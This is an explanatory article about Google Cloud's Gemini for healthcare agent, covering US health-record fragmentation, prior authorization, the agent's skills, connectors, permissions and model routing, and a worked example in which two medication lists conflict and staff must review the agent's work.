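# Gemini for healthcare: Google Cloud's AI agent for hospitals and health insurers

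## How patient records, insurance approvals and AI agents work

Gemini for healthcare is an AI agent for US hospitals and health insurers. Google Cloud, which sells Google's computing and AI services to organisations, launched it on 10 November 2026 as a preview, so customers can try it before general release. It reads patient records, insurance rules and billing data from separate systems, then prepares work for a person to check, such as a request for an insurer's approval.

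In American health care, providers deliver care and payers pay for it. Providers include hospitals, medical groups and individual clinicians. Payers include health insurers and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Each side keeps its own records, and much administrative work involves moving information between them.

### One patient's visit, scan and bill

For example, a 52-year-old woman insured through her employer might see her doctor about back pain that has started to run down one leg. Before she arrives, the front desk sends her insurer an electronic query to confirm that her cover is active. The doctor then opens the electronic health record (EHR), the software where a provider keeps patients' charts. It shows her diagnoses, medicines, allergies and earlier notes. The doctor adds a note and orders a blood test and an MRI scan of her lower spine.

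The blood sample goes to an outside laboratory, which tracks it in its own system and returns the result as a short electronic message that the EHR stores. The imaging centre keeps the scan in an image archive and often sends the doctor only the radiologist's written report. A surgeon at another hospital may therefore see the report without the images, or may see neither.

Her insurer will pay for the MRI only with prior authorization, the approval a provider must get from a payer before the payer covers certain treatments, tests or drugs. Someone at the practice reads the payer's coverage policy, searches the provider's chart for evidence that she meets it, and enters the answer in the payer's portal, a website for submitting requests and checking their status. Such requests take around 13 hours of physician and staff time per doctor each week, according to American Medical Association figures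 cited in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026).

After the scan, a coder or a billing program turns the visit into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. The provider's billing system sends the claim to a clearinghouse, a company that checks claims for formal errors and routes them to the right payer. The payer's claims system compares the claim with the patient's plan and the approval on file, and the payer pays or refuses. A refusal to approve care in advance or to pay for it afterwards is called a denial. The provider or the patient can appeal it, first to the payer and then, under most plans, to an independent reviewer. Finally, the provider bills the woman for her share. By then, the practice, laboratory, imaging centre, clearinghouse and insurer each hold only part of the information about her case.

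### Why the pieces do not join up

These organisations bought their software from different vendors at different times, and even a single doctor often has to use several products. In *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, a survey of 302 cardiologists and general physicians, 29% used just one software system a day and 36% used three or more.

Linking a patient's records is also difficult because the United States has no national patient number. Congress blocked federal money for one in 1998. The practice and the laboratory each use their own record number for the woman, and the insurer uses her member number. Software therefore has to match her records on details such as name, birth date and address, and a new surname or a mistyped date can leave her history split between two records. Laboratory results, images and claims also use different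 data standards, and the facts an insurer asks about, such as how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient has tried, may exist only in a free-text note or a scanned fax.

Hospitals also have an incentive not to share records freely, because doing so makes it easier for patients to go elsewhere, and EHR vendors have commercial reasons to control which outside products connect to their systems. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", which broadly means unreasonable interference with the exchange of records. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King noted in *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* that the prohibition carries mandatory penalties. Olsen (2026) reported in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that federal officials think fewer companies may now be impeding data exchange, though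 some could be doing so frequently.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for exchanging health records between systems, is widely used and solves part of the technical problem. It divides a record into small units of fixed types, such as a patient, a laboratory observation, a prescription or an insurance coverage. A program with permission can request all of one patient's blood-sugar results since January from an EHR and receive the values in labelled fields, with units and dates. The older method, document exchange, sends a summary of the chart as one file, which the recipient has to search for the relevant line.

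Exchange networks carry requests of both sorts between organisations. The national one is TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, which Congress called for in the Cures Act. It is a network of networks, according to ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal office for health information technology. Eleven approved networks connect directly to one another. Each connects its own participants, which may in turn connect others, and all of them accept the same agreement, so a hospital need not negotiate with every partner. The agreement permits exchange for six purposes:

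- treatment
- payment
- health care operations, such as quality improvement
- public health
- decisions on government benefits
- patients' access to their own records

TEFCA's members had exchanged about 10 million documents before 2025 and 464 million by the end of that year. In June 2026, the federal health department, HHS, announced that the total had passed 1 billion. The network reached over 110,000 clinical sites in November 2026, when the veterans' and military health systems joined, as Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*. Bryan Health in Nebraska increased its record exchanges from more than 600,000 a month to more than 800,000 after joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nebraska health system taps Epic to join national TEFCA exchange*.

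Volume is a poor measure, though, of whether the right record reaches the right doctor. Joining TEFCA is voluntary at the federal level, and just over 40% of hospitals knew of it and took part in 2025, according to ASTP/ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals' Awareness of and Plans to Participate*. Hospitals can also exchange records by other routes. In ASTP/ONC's *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2025), 76% could send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into their own, more than three times the share a decade earlier. Yet 73% still sent patient information by mail or fax, slightly more than the 71% in 2018, so newer channels have mostly added to these methods rather than replaced them.

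Staff fill the remaining gaps. "Humans are acting as an integration layer today," Aashima Gupta, Google Cloud's global director of healthcare strategy, told Gioino. Constellation Research's *AI agents aimed at healthcare, but data interoperability still a big issue* describes a disagreement over whether software agents can take over that role without repairs to the underlying systems. Kimberly Powell of the chip maker Nvidia argued that agents can work on top of outdated infrastructure through its existing interfaces. Ray Wang, Constellation's chief executive, wanted the industry to focus on making the data interoperable. These positions are closer than they look, because an agent can only reach what some interface exposes.

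### How an agent uses other software

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot open a patient's chart or look up an insurance policy. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, and it plans and carries out several steps instead of only answering.

An AI agent turns text into action through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a record search followed by a patient number and a date range. Ordinary software around the model picks up the request, checks permissions, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next step.

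The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for how AI agents call tools in other systems. A hospital or vendor places a small program, called an MCP server, in front of a system. The server lists the available tools, and any agent that follows the standard can call them. Without a shared standard, developers have to build a separate link for each pairing of agent and system. MCP does not replace FHIR, which defines the format of the health data. An MCP server may well run a FHIR query to handle a tool call.

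Suppose the practice asks an agent to prepare the approval request for the woman's MRI. The model plans to find the insurer's rule and then the supporting evidence. It calls a policy search with her insurance plan and the code for the scan, which returns a rule requiring six weeks of physiotherapy. It then calls a search of the EHR, which returns notes that cover four weeks and mention an earlier course at another clinic. The model revises its plan, calls a search of the exchange network and finds records of two more weeks. It drafts the request with a reference to each note, then stops so that a staff member can check and submit it.

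The third search was not in the original plan; the agent added it in response to an earlier result. This ability to react distinguishes an agent from a fixed script, but it also lets errors spread. If the EHR search had missed the note about the other clinic, the model could have concluded that the patient did not qualify and based the draft on that conclusion. An error can also alter the patient's chart if the agent has write-back access rather than read-only access.

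### The 28 hours of administrative work

Google bases its case for the product on the time clinicians lose to fragmented data. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), wrote that clinicians have to spend nearly 28 hours a week "manually reconciling information". The number comes from a survey The Harris Poll conducted for Google, which measured something much broader than reconciling information.

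Harris surveyed 821 people on the provider side and 209 on the payer side online between 26 August and 9 September 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Measuring the administrative burden on U.S. healthcare workers* (2024). The 821 included executives, administrators and office staff as well as clinicians, and Google Cloud did not publish how many were clinicians. Respondents selected the administrative tasks they perform every week and entered the hours for each. Harris then added up the hours and capped the total at 60. The total was nearly 28 hours for clinicians, 34 for medical office staff and 36 for insurers' claims staff.

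The long list of tasks covered insurance forms and billing codes, but also treatment notes, care plans, follow-up calls to patients, requests for laboratory work and conversations with specialists. TechTarget noted in *Google: Providers see GenAI's potential for administrative tasks* that most of the clinicians' hours went on documentation and communication. Many doctors would count much of that as care. Google Cloud published no results for reconciling information between systems, so Kurian's description does not match what Harris asked. Google's earlier account, *How gen AI can help doctors and nurses ease their administrative workloads* (Gupta, 2024), was closer. It referred to "administrative tasks" and made clear that the clinicians included nurses.

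A much larger survey by the American Medical Association, with nearly 18,000 responses from physicians in 2024, defined administrative work more narrowly. *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports that physicians said they worked an average of 57.8 hours a week, including 27.2 hours of direct patient care and 13 hours of indirect care, which includes documentation, orders and test results. Administrative tasks such as prior authorization, insurance forms and meetings took 7.3 hours. Indirect care and administration total 20.3 hours, well below the 28 hours in the other survey, although the two surveys covered different professions and tasks.

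Both surveys depend on memory, and comparisons with EHR logs, which record what users do in the software, suggest that people overestimate their EHR time. In *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool*, clinicians reported two to three times as much after-hours EHR time as the logs recorded. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, the average reported time exceeded the average logged time by more than five hours, perhaps because respondents included e-mail and other digital tasks that the log left out.

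The largest log study still shows a heavy load. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed 200,081 physicians who used Epic's EHR in outpatient care. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, they spent 5.8 hours active in the EHR, some of it during the appointments. Documentation took 2.3 of those hours and chart review 1.1. At that rate, a physician with 32 scheduled hours a week would spend about 23 hours in the EHR, but only about four on chart review, the logged activity closest to what Kurian described. Totals measured per calendar week can be far lower. Cancer specialists averaged 465 minutes, under eight hours, in 2022, according to *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. Logs can undercount work, the opposite weakness to surveys, because they miss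 phone calls and paper, and the Epic measure stops counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement.

Time-and-motion studies, in which an observer times each activity, capture more of the day but follow few people. AMA's *Allocation of physician time in ambulatory practice* summarises a well-known one, which found nearly two hours of EHR and desk work for each hour of face-to-face care. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues observed 20 emergency physicians in 2019 and published the results in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026). The median physician spent 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients, then another 1.3 hours at the computer after the shift. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* found that EHR work took 35% of the time in in-person visits among 23 clinicians in the veterans' health system.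 For nurses, the best comparison again comes from a log. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* puts time in flowsheets, the grids where nurses enter observations, at 31% of a 12-hour shift.

Together, these studies suggest that 28 hours is a believable but high total for charting, messages and paperwork. They do not show that clinicians lose that much time because systems fail to connect. An agent that reads across those systems could most directly reduce the time lost to poor connections.

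### What administration costs

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals, estimates that administration accounts for 25% to 35% of all US health spending. Gioino's article on the launch repeated the figure. The estimate comes from AHA's *Making Health Care More Affordable* (2026), a seven-page policy paper that gives no source or method for it. National health spending is above $5 trillion a year, so the low and high ends of the range differ by more than $500 billion.

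The AHA's broad definition of administration includes the staff and technology for regulatory compliance, quality reporting, contracting, billing and prior authorization. It also covers EHRs, cybersecurity tools and the analytics behind contracts that pay for results. Hospitals would keep much of this under any reform, and the AHA accepts that some of the cost is necessary. The range is therefore a poor guide to what automation could save.

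Earlier, in September 2024, the AHA cited data from Strata Decision Technology, a company that sells financial software to hospitals, that put administrative costs at more than 40% of hospitals' expenses in delivering care (AHA, 2024). That figure is a share of hospitals' own spending, whereas the 25% to 35% is a share of all health spending, including insurers' costs, drugs and doctors' practices.

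## What Google announced on 10 November 2026 and what it built on

Google Cloud released a preview of Gemini for healthcare to US customers on 10 November 2026. It designed the product for health systems, medical groups and health plans, according to *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* (Pennic, 2026). *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers pay either a fee for each employee with access or according to use. Payment by use would probably suit a hospital where many doctors and nurses open the agent only occasionally, while a team that prepares insurance requests all day might prefer the more predictable fee per employee.

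*Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the product was available only in preview. As of early December, Google appears to have set no public date for general release. On 3 December it launched MedGemma 2, an open AI model trained to interpret electronic health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*). MedGemma 2 is intended for developers who build their own clinical tools, whereas Gemini for healthcare is a ready-made agent for hospital and insurance staff, so the MedGemma 2 launch does not indicate that the preview is about to end.

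### The first customers

Google named seven launch customers, a mix of providers and payers:

| Customer | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | Payer | Health insurer |
| Hartford HealthCare | Provider | Health system in Connecticut |
| HCA Healthcare | Provider | For-profit hospital chain |
| Highmark Health | Both | Owner of an insurer and of the Allegheny Health Network hospitals |
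| Northwell Health | Provider | New York's largest health system |
| Optum | Provider and supplier | UnitedHealth Group's services business, which runs medical practices and sells services to payers and other providers |
| Stanford School of Medicine | Medical school | Its faculty also treat patients at Stanford's hospitals |

Highmark is an unusually useful test site because its hospitals could use the agent to prepare prior authorization requests, and its insurer could use it to review them.

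The list shows which organisations have agreed to try the product, but not how many of their staff use it or for which tasks. Some of these organisations may also have helped shape it. Kurian said Google built the platform by "working directly alongside our healthcare customers", and Pennic mentions academic medical centres, national health plans and health system operators as collaborators. Early praise from launch customers therefore deserves less weight than an outside evaluation.

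### Technology partners and consultancies

Seven partners, including GoodRx and UiPath, signed up on launch day, according to Constantin. GoodRx compares prescription prices at US pharmacies and issues discount coupons. UiPath sells software that automates repetitive office tasks.

If a doctor prescribed a painkiller for the woman with back pain, a nurse could ask the agent what the drug would cost near the patient's home. The agent would call GoodRx's MCP server, which uses the drug, dose, quantity and ZIP code to compare prices at local pharmacies. It would return the prices with coupons the patient could show at the counter (Pennic, 2026, *GoodRx Launches MCP Integration with Google Cloud Gemini for Healthcare*). Patients generally use GoodRx discounts instead of their insurance, so the nurse would still have to compare these prices with what the woman would pay under her plan.

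This is the first time GoodRx has used its MCP server with an enterprise customer, and it designed the server to work with other agents too. Google's rivals could therefore offer the same prices, so such links will not set Google's product apart for long.

Partners can also contribute whole agents. One is the Oncology Guideline Assistant from ASCO, the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which publishes treatment guidelines for cancer doctors.

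Seven large consultancies will help customers install the product and adapt it to their own procedures: Accenture, Cognizant, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, Slalom and Wipro. A hospital that hires one will presumably pay it on top of Google's fee. A smaller firm, AuxoAI, announced on launch day that it would connect the agent to customers' data, policies and workflows. It suggested uses including claims work, prior authorization reviews and predicting denials, but reported no measured outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *AuxoAI Joins Google Cloud’s Gemini for Healthcare Launch* (2026). AuxoAI also said that professionals would remain responsible for decisions on coverage, medical necessity and care.

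### What the preview can do now

The preview includes five ready-made skills, which are written instructions for particular workflows, and customers can write their own. A Japanese report on the launch, HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), describes five tasks that appear to correspond to them. Three are for providers:

- summarising a patient's history from the EHR and outside records, including current and resolved problems, allergies and discrepancies between medication lists
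- preparing for a visit or procedure by checking recent events, current medicines, unfinished tests and consent forms
- assembling the evidence for a prior authorization request, pointing out missing documents before submission, and drafting an appeal if the payer refuses

The other two are for payers:

- comparing an incoming request with the payer's medical policy and organising it for a reviewer
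- estimating what a member will owe for a service and checking whether a provider belongs to the plan's network

The agent can read but not change records from Epic and Oracle Health, the two largest hospital EHR vendors. Constantin reports that support for NextGen Healthcare, an EHR vendor that sells mainly to outpatient practices, is due "in the coming months", so medical groups are also among the intended customers.

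Write-back to the chart is less certain. Gioino describes the agent as read-only "for now", which suggests that Google may lift the restriction but does not commit it to doing so. While the restriction remains, the agent can draft a summary or a request, but staff have to make any resulting change to the chart.

### From searching records to delegating work

Google developed the main parts of this product over more than two years, partly in its health business and partly in its general office software. At the HIMSS health technology conference in March 2024, Google Cloud announced updates to Vertex AI Search and Healthcare Data Engine, the two main products in its early health offering, and to MedLM, its family of medical language models (Google Cloud, 2024).

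Google's sales argument for it was already about administration. Google cited an estimate from CAQH, an industry body that tracks transactions between payers and providers, that administrative costs had risen 30% in 2022 to $60 billion a year. Even the low end of the AHA's much broader estimate is more than twenty times as high.

Google Cloud made Vertex AI Search for Healthcare and Healthcare Data Engine generally available on 17 October 2024 (Google Cloud, 2024). It published the Harris Poll survey behind the 28-hour figure on the same day. Developers could build the search product into software that helps clinicians find information. Healthcare Data Engine helped organisations bring data from separate systems together on one platform. Although Google called the products "generally available", it offered them only to customers it had approved. A general release of Gemini for healthcare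 could come with similar limits.

In March, Google Cloud (2025) extended the search to information that a text search misses in tables, charts, images and medical forms. If a physiotherapy clinic had recorded the woman's visits in a table on a form, the search could now include that table. Google also moved the product to its Gemini 2.0 models, and said that one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed. Those benchmarks tested the general model, so they do not measure how often the search found the right fact in a patient's record.

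Meanwhile, Google was developing agents for office workers in every industry. In December 2024 it introduced Agentspace, which let employees search their company's systems and use agents from one place. On 9 October 2025 it launched Gemini Enterprise, which combined Agentspace's core technology with the Gemini models and with agents from Google and other companies, according to *Gemini Enterprise* (The Digital Insider, 2025). Google Cloud's chief executive said customers had moved from building applications to building agents. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025), he argued that the first wave of AI had remained in silos and could not coordinate complex work across an organisation. He made much the same argument about health care a year later.

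Google brought agents and health care together in March 2026, when it presented partnerships with five companies at that year's HIMSS conference. Outsource Accelerator's *Google Cloud’s Gemini AI reshapes global healthcare at HIMSS26* (2026) lists them:

- CVS Health, a pharmacy chain that also owns the insurer Aetna
- Highmark Health
- Humana, a health insurer
- Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company
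- Waystar, whose software helps providers to bill payers

CVS Health used the occasion to announce Health100, a subsidiary that sells health technology services based on AI agents. Gupta (2026) gave Google's reasoning in *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action*. She wrote that the industry had digitised its records but may only have exchanged paper files for a mass of data that is even harder to navigate. Search helps a clinician find something in that data, while an agent can also do the next task with what it finds.

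Waystar reported the most specific results. It had worked with Google since 2024, and it said its AI platform had since then prevented more than $15 billion in denied claims and cut the time spent on appeals and recovery by about 90% (MedCity News, 2026). Both figures are Waystar's own, and the first depends on an estimate of how many claims payers would otherwise have refused. Neither shows how much Google's models contributed compared with the rest of Waystar's software. Of the five March partners, only Highmark is among the seven launch customers Google named in November.

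In April 2026 Google renamed Vertex AI, its platform for developers, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. It also added skills, long-running agents, and an inbox for supervising those agents to the Gemini Enterprise app (Kurian, *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*, 2026). *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the renamed platform offered Google-managed MCP servers and more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude. The article also reports that Google absorbed Agentspace at Cloud Next, although Gemini Enterprise had contained Agentspace's core technology since October 2025.

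Health companies could already add their own agents at this stage. Synthpop, which makes an agent that coordinates a patient's care, became the first health care partner in Gemini Enterprise's gallery of outside agents that April.

Google introduced the last general component, the Gemini agent, in October 2026 at its annual Gemini at Work event. Kurian calls it a "single, always-on agent for work". Employees can delegate tasks to it instead of first choosing a specialised agent from a gallery. It retains context about the organisation, sends different tasks to different models, and works inside the software a company already uses, within each employee's access rights.

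Gemini for healthcare followed a month later. Google's general products already had skills, MCP connections, outside agents and a choice of models. The November launch added skills for clinical and insurance work, connectors to EHRs and claims systems, and health care partners such as GoodRx and ASCO.

Gemini for healthcare also handles hospital data differently from Healthcare Data Engine, which was meant to bring the data together first, as a foundation for AI. The new product reads data in the systems where it is already stored, and Pennic reports that customers do not have to move or restructure it. That brings Google closer to Powell's side of the argument about outdated infrastructure. Reading the data in place should make the product quicker to install, but the agent will still have to deal with mismatched and incomplete records.

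### One of several industry versions

Google Cloud had already built versions of Gemini for government, financial services and legal work. This approach makes commercial sense because Google can develop one general agent, then add the instructions, connections and partners that each industry needs. Both improvements and faults in the shared agent could affect several industries at once.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $123 billion a year, according to Constantin. *Gemini Enterprise* (Pichai, 2025) reported that the annual rate had just passed $50 billion in the second quarter of 2025. These figures cover everything Google Cloud sells, including rented computing power and office software, and both quarters ended before Gemini for healthcare was available. They suggest that Google can afford to develop the product for years, but they are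 not evidence of demand from hospitals or insurers.

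## How Gemini for healthcare carries out a task

A nurse might give Gemini for healthcare a goal, such as "prepare the chart for tomorrow's ten o'clock appointment", and the agent plans the steps itself. The general Gemini agent it is built on works the same way. "You give it objectives, not instructions," Kurian said at the general agent's launch, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*.

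The agent's plan depends largely on the skill for that kind of task. Connectors and partner tools determine what information the agent can reach, and a language model does the reading and writing.

### Skills

A skill contains instructions and background information about the workflow. According to Pennic, experts write the skills that Google supplies. The model reads the skill together with the user's request, so the skill works like a long, careful prompt. A hospital can therefore change how the agent does a task by editing the skill's text, without retraining the model.

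A skill for preparing an appointment might contain:

- the situations in which the agent should use it
- the records to collect, such as notes since the last visit
- rules for handling them, such as reporting any difference between two medicine lists without choosing between them
- the format of the result, such as one page with a source beside each finding
- the point at which the agent should stop and wait for a person

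The five ready-made skills draw on different material and produce different results for staff to check:

| Skill | Main material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | EHR and outside records | One summary that marks conflicts between records |
| Visit preparation | Recent events, medicines, open tests and consent forms | A list of points to deal with at the visit |
| Prior authorization and appeals | The chart and the payer's policy | A draft request or appeal, with missing documents listed |
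| Review of incoming requests | The provider's submission and the payer's policy | An organised case that links each finding to a document or policy |
| Benefits check | The booklet that describes a member's plan | An estimate of the member's cost, broken down by step |

The breakdown that HelenTech describes in the benefits check can help staff catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the woman with back pain asks her insurer what her MRI will cost her. The agreed price is $1,200. Her deductible, the amount she pays each year before the insurer starts to pay, is $1,500, and she has already paid $1,100 of it. Once she has met the deductible, she pays 20% of any further costs. She therefore owes the remaining $400 of the deductible plus 20% of the other $800, or $560 in total. An agent that read the deductible in the booklet but missed her earlier payments would arrive at $1,200. A staff member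 who saw only that total might pass it on, but a breakdown would show the full $1,500 deductible in its first line, where the mistake is easy to spot.

Customers can also write their own skills. Dotson reports that users of the general Gemini agent can ask it to turn a task into a reusable template and then publish it in a company-wide registry. A nurse at a spine clinic might prepare one chart with the agent and tell it to add the date of the last steroid injection and any blood thinners. She could then have the agent save the corrected procedure as a skill for her colleagues to use the next day.

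Mistakes can spread just as quickly. A template made from one patient's chart may lack a rule for patients who are pregnant or who had surgery elsewhere. A hospital would be wise to have a clinician test each new skill on a range of old charts before anyone else uses it. Even when a skill is well written, a language model may fail to apply one instruction among many when it processes a long chart, whereas ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time.

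### Connectors and permissions

The agent's connectors give it access to health records, billing platforms, clinical guidelines and Medicare datasets, according to Constantin. The guidelines help the agent interpret a patient's records. Medicare publishes its coverage rules and the prices it pays, which could help staff who prepare claims.

The general Gemini agent also connects to office software such as Microsoft Office, Teams and Slack, and to databases such as Snowflake and BigQuery. A hospital that keeps its referral rules in a shared document could presumably let the agent read them.

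Connectors inherit the permissions already set in each system. When a nurse asks for a chart, the EHR checks what the nurse's role allows and returns only records the nurse could open without the agent. If the hospital changes the nurse's role or closes the account, the agent's access changes too. The hospital does not have to maintain a second set of access rules that could become inconsistent with the first.

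Two people can therefore get different summaries of the same patient. Federal law gives extra protection to records from addiction treatment programmes, so a hospital may let only a few staff open them. If a patient takes buprenorphine for opioid dependence, the doctor who treats the dependence would see it in the agent's summary, but a nurse in the spine clinic might not. The nurse's summary would then match every record the agent could read but omit a medicine that interacts with opioid painkillers. A notice that the agent could not open some records would help, but the notice itself could reveal something private.

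Permissions designed for people may also be too broad for software. Many hospitals let clinicians open almost any chart so that they can act in an emergency, and the hospitals check the access logs afterwards. An agent with the same permissions could read far more charts in an hour than any clinician.

According to Dotson, the Gemini agent can create smaller agents that have their own identities, e-mail addresses and storage, and that can use only the context the user or team provides. A hospital would have to decide whose permissions apply to such an agent before letting it prepare the next day's charts unattended overnight.

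### Partner agents and outside tools

Some tasks need knowledge or data that neither Google nor the hospital has. For cancer care, the agent can work with ASCO's Oncology Guideline Assistant. Gioino reports that it can also search guidelines from the BMJ, the British medical publisher.

In a typical case, an oncologist might be about to see a woman whose breast cancer has returned. The Gemini agent would collect the cancer's stage, the tumour's laboratory results and her treatments so far. ASCO's agent would compare these with the society's guidelines and return the recommendations that apply. The oncologist would then decide whether they suit the patient.

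The recommendation from ASCO's agent depends heavily on the facts the Gemini agent sends it. A breast cancer that returns can lose the hormone receptors the original tumour had, and hormone treatment works only against tumours that have them. The chart may therefore contain two biopsies with different results. If the Gemini agent sends the older result, ASCO's agent could recommend a treatment that suits the original tumour but not the current one.

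Pathway Assistant, an earlier chatbot built with Gemini, shows one way to search guidelines. Google Cloud says it answers questions about clinical pathways, the step-by-step plans that hospitals use to treat particular conditions. Gemini first extracts key details from each PDF, and clinicians curate them. When someone asks a question, the chatbot searches those details, selects the most relevant PDFs and reads their text, flowcharts and diagrams. If the question is unclear, it asks a clarifying question. ASCO's agent may work differently, but it also has to handle charts, because they contain much of a guideline's advice and a simple text search would miss it.

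GoodRx's price search involves less interpretation. According to Pennic, it queries live data, whereas some earlier tools used a stored copy that soon went out of date. Live data matters because pharmacy prices change often.

Errors are most likely in the details that the model enters for the search. For example, a patient who takes a tablet twice a day needs 60 tablets for 30 days. If the model enters 30, GoodRx will return a correct price for half the supply, and nothing in the answer will look wrong.

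### Which model does the work

Customers can choose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin reports that simple administrative tasks go to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work goes to stronger ones. In the general Gemini agent, a small model called Gemini Flash can handle simple daily tasks, while a flagship model such as Argon handles long ones. MediaPost's *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (2026) describes this routing as a way to control costs.

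Routing simple tasks to a cheaper model could save a lot of money. Suppose a hospital gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day, 800 of them simple, and a task costs 50 cents on a strong model and 5 cents on a cheap one (these prices are invented). Running everything on the strong model would cost $500 a day. With routing, the simple tasks would cost $40 and the other 200 would cost $100, for a total of $140, or 72% less. A customer that pays by usage would benefit directly. If the customer pays a fee per employee, Google would keep the saving unless it lowered the fee.

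Routing makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict because the difficulty of a task is not always clear at the start. For example, listing a patient's medicines looks like a simple administrative task, but two lists may disagree. A cheaper model might merge them without mentioning the disagreement, whereas a stronger model would detect that one medicine makes another dangerous.

Different models can also summarise the same chart differently. One may mention a medicine that a doctor stopped last month, and another may leave it out. Even a single model's summaries can vary between runs.

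This adds to the testing required. A hospital that used all five skills with one model from each of the three companies would have 15 combinations to check, and would need to repeat some checks whenever a company updated its model. Since customers can choose their models, a hospital could presumably use one fixed model for clinical summaries and allow routing only for administrative work. That would cost more, but staff could learn how one model behaves and compare its results over time.

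### Preparing a chart when two medicine lists disagree

This case is invented, and the exact sequence of searches in Google's product may differ. The woman's back pain has not improved, and she is about to see a spine specialist about a steroid injection. The specialist's clinic keeps its charts in Epic, but the health system it belongs to recently bought a hospital that still uses Oracle Health.

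Three weeks before the appointment, that hospital treated the woman for a blood clot in her leg. Its doctors put her on apixaban, a blood thinner, and took her off naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that increases the risk of bleeding. Nobody updated the clinic's chart with these changes.

When a nurse asks the agent to prepare for the visit, the agent reads the visit preparation skill and plans its searches. It first has to match the woman's records in the two systems. It then uses the nurse's permissions to search each EHR for the woman's medicines, allergies, recent notes, unfinished tests and consent forms.

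The agent next has to line up the two medicine lists. One may use a brand name such as Eliquis where the other has apixaban, so it must compare ingredients and doses as well as words. The comparison should produce something like this:

| Medicine | Clinic's chart in Epic | Hospital's chart in Oracle Health | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | 500 mg twice a day, active | Stopped | Conflict |
| Apixaban | No entry | 10 mg twice a day for seven days, then 5 mg twice a day | Missing from the clinic's chart |
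| Lisinopril, for blood pressure | 10 mg once a day | 10 mg once a day | None |

A good summary would put the first two lines at the top, because taking naproxen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. It would also cite the sources for each finding. For naproxen, it would cite the clinic's prescription and the hospital's discharge note, with their dates, so the nurse could see that the hospital's information is newer.

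The agent should not conclude from the dates that the hospital's list is right. The woman may never have collected the apixaban, or another doctor may have changed the prescription since. The nurse has to open both sources and then ask the woman what she takes.

Suppose she takes the apixaban and has stopped the naproxen, but has been buying ibuprofen at the supermarket for her back. Ibuprofen is in the same group of painkillers as naproxen and carries a similar bleeding risk. Neither EHR lists the ibuprofen, so no search of them could have found it.

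The nurse now has to correct the clinic's chart by hand. She ends the naproxen entry, adds the apixaban at its current dose of 5 mg and records the ibuprofen. The specialist decides what to do about the injection. Blood thinners increase the risk of bleeding around the spinal cord, but stopping one so soon after a clot could allow another to form. The specialist would probably postpone the injection and speak to the doctor treating the clot.

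### What source citations catch

Kurian promises "verifiable evidence", and users can verify the agent's work mainly by following its citations. Competing tools offer similar citations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes a connection to Epic that summarises a patient's record before a visit and points back to the supporting information.

Citations are most useful for catching invented facts. If the summary listed a penicillin allergy that was not in the source, the nurse would see the mistake as soon as she opened the source.

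They work less well when the source is real but the model has misread it. For example, the summary might give the woman's apixaban dose as 10 mg twice a day and cite the hospital's list, which does contain that dose. A nurse who glanced at the source could see "10 mg" and move on. She would have to read the whole entry to learn that the dose fell to 5 mg after the first week.

Omissions are even harder to catch. If the hospital had registered the woman under a new surname, the agent might not find her in Oracle Health. Its summary would then list naproxen and lisinopril, each with a correct citation to the clinic's chart. The nurse could check every cited source and still not learn about the clot or the blood thinner.

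Checking sources also takes time. If a summary has 30 findings and each source takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes ten minutes, which could be much of the time the agent saved. Staff will probably open only the sources for findings that look surprising or important. Putting conflicts first in the summary helps them choose, as long as the agent has recognised the conflicts.

### Why the agent cannot change the chart

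The agent has read-only access, so a doctor or nurse must make every change. With write-back access, the agent could have updated the clinic's medicine list, which would have saved the nurse some typing. But if it had matched the woman with the wrong patient in Oracle Health, it could have added a blood thinner to the chart of someone who does not take one. Other clinicians, the pharmacy's safety checks and later AI summaries might then have relied on that incorrect entry.

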